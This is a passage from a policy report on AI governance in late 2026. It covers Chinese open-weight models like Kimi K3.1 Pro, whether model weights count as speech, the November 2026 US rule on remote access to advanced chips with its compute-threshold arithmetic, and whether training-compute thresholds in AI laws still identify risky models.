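Chinese developers sometimes offer a model online shortly before publishing its weights, which gives outsiders time to test it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro over the internet on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. American testers could use that time to warn hospitals and banks, but only the Chinese government could stop the publication. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release, which would help defenders but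 would not keep the model from attackers.

Beijing has not settled on a policy for open-weight models. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

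#### Hosting and assistance

Large open models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 6 terabytes, and holding them in memory takes 75 Nvidia H100 chips. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to about 19. Most people who want to use the model will have to go through a company that hosts it.

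A government could forbid its cloud companies to host a particular model, or require them to watch for misuse and close suspicious accounts. It could also bar its citizens from helping a foreign military adapt a model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but says the firms that provide access are often best placed to act. CNAS proposes security-testing practices for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers.

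These measures could stop a criminal who has no hardware and rents it from an American company. They would not stop someone who uses a foreign host, an intelligence service with its own data centre, or someone who runs a smaller model on a laptop.

#### Chips

Limits on chips affect the training of the next model and how many copies of the current one a country can run at once. They have no effect on someone who already has both the weights and enough chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that China's open approach had helped its laboratories stay near the frontier despite significant shortages of computing power. According to another article in Just Security, export controls may still gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

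### Are weights speech?

A US law requiring permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require government approval before people speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

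The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a controlled export. When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program, officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the code was expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it, even though it also performed a function. The panel struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm limit on delay and provided no court review.

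The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the dispute ended before the court ruled. Lawfare notes that other courts have cited the opinion widely although it has no legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code could be protected speech, but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The encryption cases therefore established fairly well that source code can be speech, but left open when the government may require a licence for it.

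A more recent decision, from the Third Circuit in February 2026, is less helpful to developers. The court agreed that code could be protected speech but ruled against Defense Distributed, which publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, because the company had not shown that its code was expressive (Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026)).

That would be difficult to show for weights. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody writes a model's weights by hand. A person who opened the file would see trillions of numbers with no readable message.

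The best argument for First Amendment protection concerns the text a model produces and the choices behind its weights. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer's choice of training data, goals and guardrails is a form of editorial control. The Supreme Court protected editorial control in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Another essay in Lawfare argues that rules aimed at language models deserve strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove a compelling need and use the least restrictive means.

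Barthold's argument would be very strong against a law that punished a model for its political opinions. It is weaker against a law that applies only to models that can break into well-defended networks, because a court could see that as regulating what the file does. The public could still read the model's answers if the developer offered it online. But officials might use a security rule as a pretext, so the procedure matters even if weights turn out not to be speech.

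The Bernstein panel's objections, together with the Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland*, suggest what a licensing law would need:

- published criteria, so that officials can't refuse a model because they dislike its views
- a short deadline for the government's decision
- a prompt court ruling, with the burden of proof on the government

The June letter to Anthropic, which had no end date or technical standard, would have been a poor model for such a law. The 2018 export control statute also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although people can still bring constitutional claims. A classified threshold like the NSA's would conflict with the need for published criteria, because a developer can't contest a standard it isn't allowed to see. Congress would probably have to write a new law to meet these conditions.

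### Chinese models in American companies

Export law covers what leaves the United States, so it mostly doesn't cover an American company that downloads a Chinese model. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the listing restricts what companies may send to Zhipu, and downloading its weights doesn't send it anything.

The 20 November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar examined three companies. Bot Mutiny summarises what they told the committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States for an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting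 only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

According to the report, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. The best American open model ranked tenth in a list the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The chairmen attribute part of this success to copying, citing a September advisory in which US agencies assessed that six Chinese developers had trained on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale.

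The report's main recommendation for government purchasing is to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. It would also bar them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The contract bar would depend on that list, since a contractor that used Cursor might not have known it was using a Chinese model.

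These are proposals, but one narrower restriction already exists. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is only partly convincing, because models can be much easier to replace than radio towers, though they are harder to trace, as the report argues. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately.

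Beijing also cannot switch off a copy that an American company has downloaded, for the same reason that Washington cannot. It could stop the release of newer models, and some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Hidden flaws are a better reason for the bar. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cited research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A federal agency could reasonably refuse that risk even if the model were cheap and easy to replace. The bar would not stop hackers from using the same models.

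### What Moonshot left out of training

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce that danger by removing cyberattack material from the training data. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying ability in the weights. Removing the material was meant to leave less ability for anyone who stripped out the refusals to recover. Moonshot announced the change as fears grew that more autonomous AI could increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

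| Model | Score on a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the change | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the change | 81% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores that show a real but modest effect. The model failed twice as often as it would have without the change, but kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. Much of that improvement probably came from better programming and planning, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells for coding. Anyone with enough computing power can also train the published model on the missing material.

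## Limits on chips and remote computing power, October 2022 to November 2026

The US government can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but since October 2022 it has tried to limit the chips on which Chinese companies train their models. For four years the limits depended on where a chip went and who received it, so Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. A rule of 19 November 2026 restricts those rentals by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

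### The first chip rules and the rental gap

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, controlled advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It covered a chip only if the chip was fast and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and based the control on total processing performance (TPP) and performance per square millimetre.

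By 2026 a company also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any firm that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent was. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the controls by buying the chips through a Singapore subsidiary.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump ruled out sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China in 2025 but has cleared exports of the older H200. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 is more than three times the main threshold of the 2023 rule.

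A Chinese company that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could still rent them. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated renting out computing power as outside the export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have needed a licence. For example, a Malaysian company could buy chips and keep them in Johor while engineers in Beijing trained a model on them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

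The Commerce Department had drafted rules to address parts of this problem, including one on sales to Malaysia and Thailand, but shelved them. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, Stanciuc reports, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where black markets moved chips into China and the countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement team because the remote use was legal.

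### Section 744.24

BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to process the licences and find the companies that don't apply.

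The main control is in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the company knows the chip will go into a data centre anywhere abroad that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. The rule also covers indirect access, so a customer can't avoid it by renting through a reseller.

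Those customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, and Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Restricted customers therefore include a Chinese company's subsidiary in Amsterdam but not a Dutch company's subsidiary in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that applied to chips for China in 2023.

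The control continues to apply after the first sale. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese company enough of them to exceed the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain small amounts of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply here. A foreign-made server is covered if it contains a covered chip.

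Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough, so an operator that applies in January depends on BIS to decide quickly. The rule also allows 30 days for some shipments already in transit to arrive. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, gives the last day as 21 December.

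"Commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because the government considers them less of a threat. The exemption could be hard to police because a Chinese social media company may have good reason to rent thousands of chips for recommendations, but could use many of them to train a language model without the operator noticing.

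### How much computing power is "significant"?

The rule sets the line at 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of the chips involved. For the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, the line is equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

Dividing by the bit length gives the speed of the whole group:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

At 40 per cent utilisation, the rate falls to 3 × 10^17 operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, the chips run twice as fast at the same TPP, so training takes half as long. The table shows how long a customer at the threshold would need to train models of different sizes.

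| Training compute | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 (a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens) | Under 8 months | Under 4 months |
| 10^25 (the EU's threshold) | About 13 months | About 6 months |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10^26 (the threshold in the US state laws) | Over 10 years | Over 5 years |

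A company that rents just under the limit can't train a model of 10^26 operations in any useful time. It could train the first model in the table, which might be quite capable. Using newer chips doesn't change these times, because the limit is on total computing power rather than the number of chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a customer reaches the limit with about 330 of them.

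The line limits how fast a customer can compute at any moment, not the total. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for one day can perform about 3.4 × 10^23 operations and is far above the line, while one who rents 700 for a year can perform about 25 times as many and is below it. That favours customers who can wait, but it also makes the rule easier to apply, since an operator knows how many chips it has rented out and doesn't have to estimate the size of a training run.

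The limit affects companies that run models as well as those that train them. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 75 H100s to hold its uncompressed weights, so 760 chips could hold ten copies. That might be enough for a small business service but not for a chatbot with tens of millions of users.

#### Linked data centres

The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings.

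If an operator with five sites gave a Chinese customer the use of 700 H100s at each, every site would be below the limit, at about 11 million TPP. If the sites were linked, the total would be about 55 million TPP, more than four times the limit, and the 3,500 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 12 weeks.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there may pass chips on to someone else. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

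The evidence of diversion is substantial but harder to interpret than it looks. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is very roughly a million H100s, if each uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. They cite customs records in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending.

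Much of that gap arises because Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The records show that servers take this route, but ordinary servers can take it legally. Price is better evidence, because servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. Some could have been H200s, which Trump had cleared for China.

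Officials have also been investigating the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

American companies can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exclusion applies only to the country licence, so an American company that rents enough chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer still needs a licence under section 744.24.

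The table applies both controls to a shipment of new H100s, assuming that the exporter knows who the data centre's customers are.

| Data centre | Customer from China | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American company's, in Malaysia | None | No, if the exporter files reports |
| American company's, in Malaysia | AI company using 900 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysian company's, in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
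| French company's, in France | AI company using 700 H100s | No |
| French company's, in France | AI company using 900 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| French company's, in France | Retailer using 900 H100s for recommendations | No |

The rule also makes it harder for a company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

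### What a data centre operator has to do

An operator outside the United States that wants to comply has to find out:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies
- who is using any computing power that it rents out through a reseller
- how much TPP it provides to restricted customers at each site and across linked sites
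- whether a customer that claims the recommender exemption qualifies for it

Ownership can change during a contract, so checking it once isn't enough. An operator just below the threshold also has to check whether an upgrade would exceed it. If it replaces a Chinese customer's 700 H100s with 700 B200s, the total rises from 11 million TPP to 25 million.

The export regulations generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years. To defend itself later, an operator would need its ownership checks, its contracts and a dated record of how many chips each restricted customer could use. If it treats its sites as separate, it would also need evidence of how their networks are set up.

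The operator has to apply for a licence before it takes a restricted customer over the limit. Exporters have to check their customers too, so Nvidia or a server maker will probably ask the operator who its tenants are before shipping more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule mentions regular reports only for the exclusion covering American companies. The government might therefore learn nothing about a Chinese company that rents 700 chips for a year. The cloud proposal of January 2024 would have required American providers to report large foreign training runs, but it never took effect.

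### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, the deleted parts include classification 4E091, which controlled closed model weights, and several licence exceptions. The rule removed the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and restored the older requirements for particular groups of countries.

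An American developer therefore no longer needs a licence under that control to send closed weights to an Indian company, and the export regulations no longer treat models differently based on their training compute. Other export controls still apply, and BIS can still send the developer an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which helps section 744.24 reach chips made abroad.

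### Is the rule worth its cost?

A chip in Johor can train a model as well as the same chip in Shanghai. If the United States has good reason to require a licence for the chip in Shanghai, it is hard to justify not requiring one for remote access to the chip in Johor. BIS makes essentially this argument when it says that the rule aligns protections for remote access with those for physical shipments. The rule's introduction lists the uses that worry the government, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that he said China had exploited for years.

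Rented chips had one advantage for the United States over chips inside China, because the company renting them out can switch them off. Parekh argues that the US government chose the system that let Malaysian data centres serve Chinese companies, and had good reasons. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips may buy smuggled ones or turn to Chinese suppliers, and American officials would then have less influence over it. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home and run them abroad. Training at home would still slow them down, as the US government wants, if they can't get enough good chips there.

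The rule affected business before BIS announced any licence decisions. According to press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. These effects show that the industry takes the rule seriously, but they fall partly on operators with no Chinese customers. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), which supports some restrictions, warned a few days before the rule appeared that poorly designed ones would damage American interests.

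#### Counting linked sites

Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are combined to be key issues in companies' comments. Ordinary cloud companies balance workloads and copy data between sites so that their services survive a power cut. Those links may be far too slow to train one model across all the sites, but the rule could still count the sites as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for restricted customers from the rest.

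The definition may also be too narrow. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, without any operator being above the threshold. Training a single large model on them would be very difficult, but the company could use them to run chatbots, generate training data or test ideas for its next model. A limit on each customer's total would prevent this, but no operator could check it alone, because none would know what the customer rented elsewhere.

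#### Data centres that relied on the old opinions

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators have reason to be concerned, because many could have signed contracts and borrowed money on the understanding that renting out computing power was legal. Wiley also describes it as legal before November.

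If BIS means that some of those arrangements were already illegal, it will have to explain why its opinions suggested they were legal. In its introduction to the rule, BIS also calls section 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension of existing controls", which would be odd descriptions of something the law already required. But the opinions never protected companies that smuggled chips or lied to exporters.

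#### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether the bureau could police cloud contracts. The rule partly avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips rather than the rental. That works well when someone is about to ship a chip or an operator changes how it uses one.

The threat of "future export restrictions" works less well for chips that are already in place and have served Chinese customers for years. It matters to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but one that has all the chips it needs, and customers willing to pay for them, has much less to lose.

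BIS also has to identify the real owners of companies that may have been set up to hide who owns them, often in countries where it can't easily inspect a building or demand documents. The rule therefore also puts pressure on governments. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia's government could inspect a data centre in Johor far more easily than BIS, and the threat of these penalties gives it a reason to do so.

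The largest gap is chips in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company might therefore use 10,000 chips in Virginia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need to rent 800 to it.

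### Comments and pending bills

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force because it is an interim final rule. BIS could change the threshold or the definition of linked sites after that date, but it doesn't have to. The deadline for existing services is only 29 days after comments close, so operators can't count on a revision before they need their licences.

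Congress could give BIS firmer authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote access directly, without relying on the movement of a chip. That could extend its controls to data centres inside the United States. The Senate had not yet passed the bill by early December, and Stanciuc expects Nvidia and its competitors to fight any limit on access to data centres overseas. Nanos and colleagues also list a second bill, the MATCH Act, among the measures they expect to follow.

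## Whether compute thresholds still pick out the right models

The frontier laws of the EU, South Korea and three US states pick out models mainly by training compute, unlike the November rule on rented chips, which regulates hardware. Their thresholds are based on the assumption that the models trained with the most compute most need watching. Researchers disagreed about that assumption before most of the laws took effect, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 helps show who was right.

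### The dispute in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024) supported compute thresholds as a first filter. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave practical reasons for basing rules on compute: large clusters of chips are hard to hide, officials can count the chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and very few companies make them.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker replied the same year that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She expected thresholds fixed in law to fail. Heim and Koessler also considered compute an imperfect measure of risk, so much of the disagreement was about how long it would stay useful.

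### How many models are above the lines

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, in a list that ends in mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 did too. Only nine of the 33 have what Epoch considers high-precision estimates, based on details such as the model's size or the chips used. For many of the others, Epoch worked backwards from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, so a model listed at 2 × 10^25 could be below 10^25. The method also tends to overestimate compute for models that were trained efficiently. It gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, which had taken only 10^24.

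The same list has two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, with a well-supported estimate of 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative. Forecasters expected many more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in spending, chips and the length of training runs. It counted only notable models and excluded later versions built on the same training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) made a separate forecast for both thresholds.

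| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more uncertain | 1, plus 1 speculative | Epoch AI's list |
| Start of 2027 | No forecast | About 30 (range 10 to 80) | Epoch AI's forecast |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 81 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 2030 | No forecast | 235 (range 61 to 528) | Epoch AI's forecast |

The forecast for 2027 is hard to check because developers usually keep their compute secret. Anthropic disclosed a little on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*,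 2026). Another user replied that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could still have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

The 10^26 threshold may still cover a developer's best model while missing others that are nearly as capable. California requires no release report for a Claude model below the threshold, although Anthropic must publish a safety framework if it has trained any model above it.

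McCandlish said Anthropic had recommended since June that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10^25, and that this would probably affect Anthropic more than its competitors because Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A lower threshold alone would probably not have brought the break-in under SB 53, because the law defines an incident narrowly.

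### Four ways the link has weakened

#### More efficient training

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public datasets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

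Those runs used one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26-operation run. Patel and Han think that improvements in data may matter less for large models, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. The rate at the frontier could therefore be quite different.

Training methods may have started improving faster recently. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as from 2022 until then. If better methods caused the acceleration, compute thresholds are going out of date much faster than they used to.

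gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Some of the improvement would then have come from larger runs, which a compute threshold is good at catching. The loss figures alone can't settle this.

#### Distillation

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The compute this saves depends on both models and on what the small one has to learn, so a single figure would mean little. Some arithmetic still shows how distillation affects the amount of compute that counts toward a legal threshold.

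Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 30 billion. Writing the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 operations in total. Training the small model on it takes another 9 × 10^23. The EU counts both, and the sum of 4.9 × 10^24 is less than half its threshold for systemic risk. It doesn't count the operations used to train the larger model. The small model would probably be weaker overall, but it might nearly match the larger one on the task that worries a regulator.

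#### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code and are rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). The models did not all take the index's tests under the same settings.

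California and the EU count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so developers can't avoid a threshold by moving training work there. But a given number of operations may now produce much more capability than it did when lawmakers chose the thresholds. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining.

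#### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better if it works longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) includes a test in which computing power rose 10,000-fold without performance leveling off, though a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much. Training thresholds don't count this computation, and adding it would be difficult because it depends on how each customer uses the model after release.

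Running AI models is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study that found falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year on two mathematics benchmarks. These figures are for running models, so they can't be used to work out how fast training compute is falling. They do mean that a customer with a fixed budget can get far more out of a model below the threshold each year.

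### A 10^26 model, three years later

Suppose a model trained in 2024 took just over 10^26 operations, and that the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year. In 2027 it would take:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

The table compares each year's equivalent with the thresholds in the laws that now exist.

| Year | Compute for the same ability | US state laws and South Korea (10^26) | EU systemic risk (10^25) | EU basic duties (10^23) |
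|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | Above | Above | Above |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Below | Above | Above |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Below | Above | Above |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Above |

A company whose largest model is the 2027 equivalent does not have to publish a safety framework or report incidents under the state laws, and Illinois will not require it to hire an auditor. South Korea's safety duties don't apply either. In the EU, the company does not have to give the two-week notice, assess systemic risk or meet the cybersecurity duty unless the Commission designates the model, but it still has the basic documentation and copyright duties.

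The company could also train the model without attracting much attention. Training would take less than five months at 16-bit precision on about 760 H100 chips, the most a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese customers without a US licence.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At the 1.9-fold rate from Patel and Han's small models, the 2027 equivalent would take about 1.5 × 10^25 operations and still exceed the EU's threshold.

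Whether a threshold still picks out the right models also depends on which risks governments are worried about. A model that matches the best of 2024 will be well behind the frontier in 2027, and organisations defending their networks will have stronger ones. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a better model exists. If training a model with that ability took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and the compute required fell threefold each year, an equivalent model could be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold by 2029.

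### Choosing a different trigger

A good trigger would let developers know before training whether they must comply. It would also be hard to evade and would exempt small developers.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Hard to evade? | Spares small developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Less and less, as training becomes more efficient | Yes, if the threshold is high |
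| Revenue | Yes | Fairly, if affiliates' revenue counts | Yes, but also well-funded companies with no sales |
| Classified capability test | No | Yes, if the test is compulsory | Mostly, since few could build such a model |
| Duties on the company | Yes | Yes, for companies already covered | Yes, if only large AI budgets count |
| Compute threshold revised by regulators | Yes, unless it changes during training | More than a fixed one | Depends on where regulators set it |

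A revenue threshold can't work alone, because it would cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarkets. It is useful for deciding which AI developers can afford the heavier duties, and the state laws use it that way.

A capability test is the only one of the five that measures danger directly, but the National Security Agency's version covers only hacking and is voluntary.

Placing duties on companies rather than on individual models would best address the gap that Anthropic disclosed. A law could cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on developing AI, and apply to all its most capable models, including those it uses only internally. The company would then gain nothing by keeping a model just below a threshold. It would need only one safety framework, so growth in the number of models would matter less. The law could still miss a newcomer that built a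 dangerous model cheaply through distillation, so it would need a capability test as a backstop.

More efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold, while the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better training methods, highly promising. In the worked example, effective compute would stay at 10^26 in 2024 terms. But regulators would have to agree on the adjustment, and after three years, assuming a threefold annual gain instead of a 1.9-fold one changes the result by a factor of about four.

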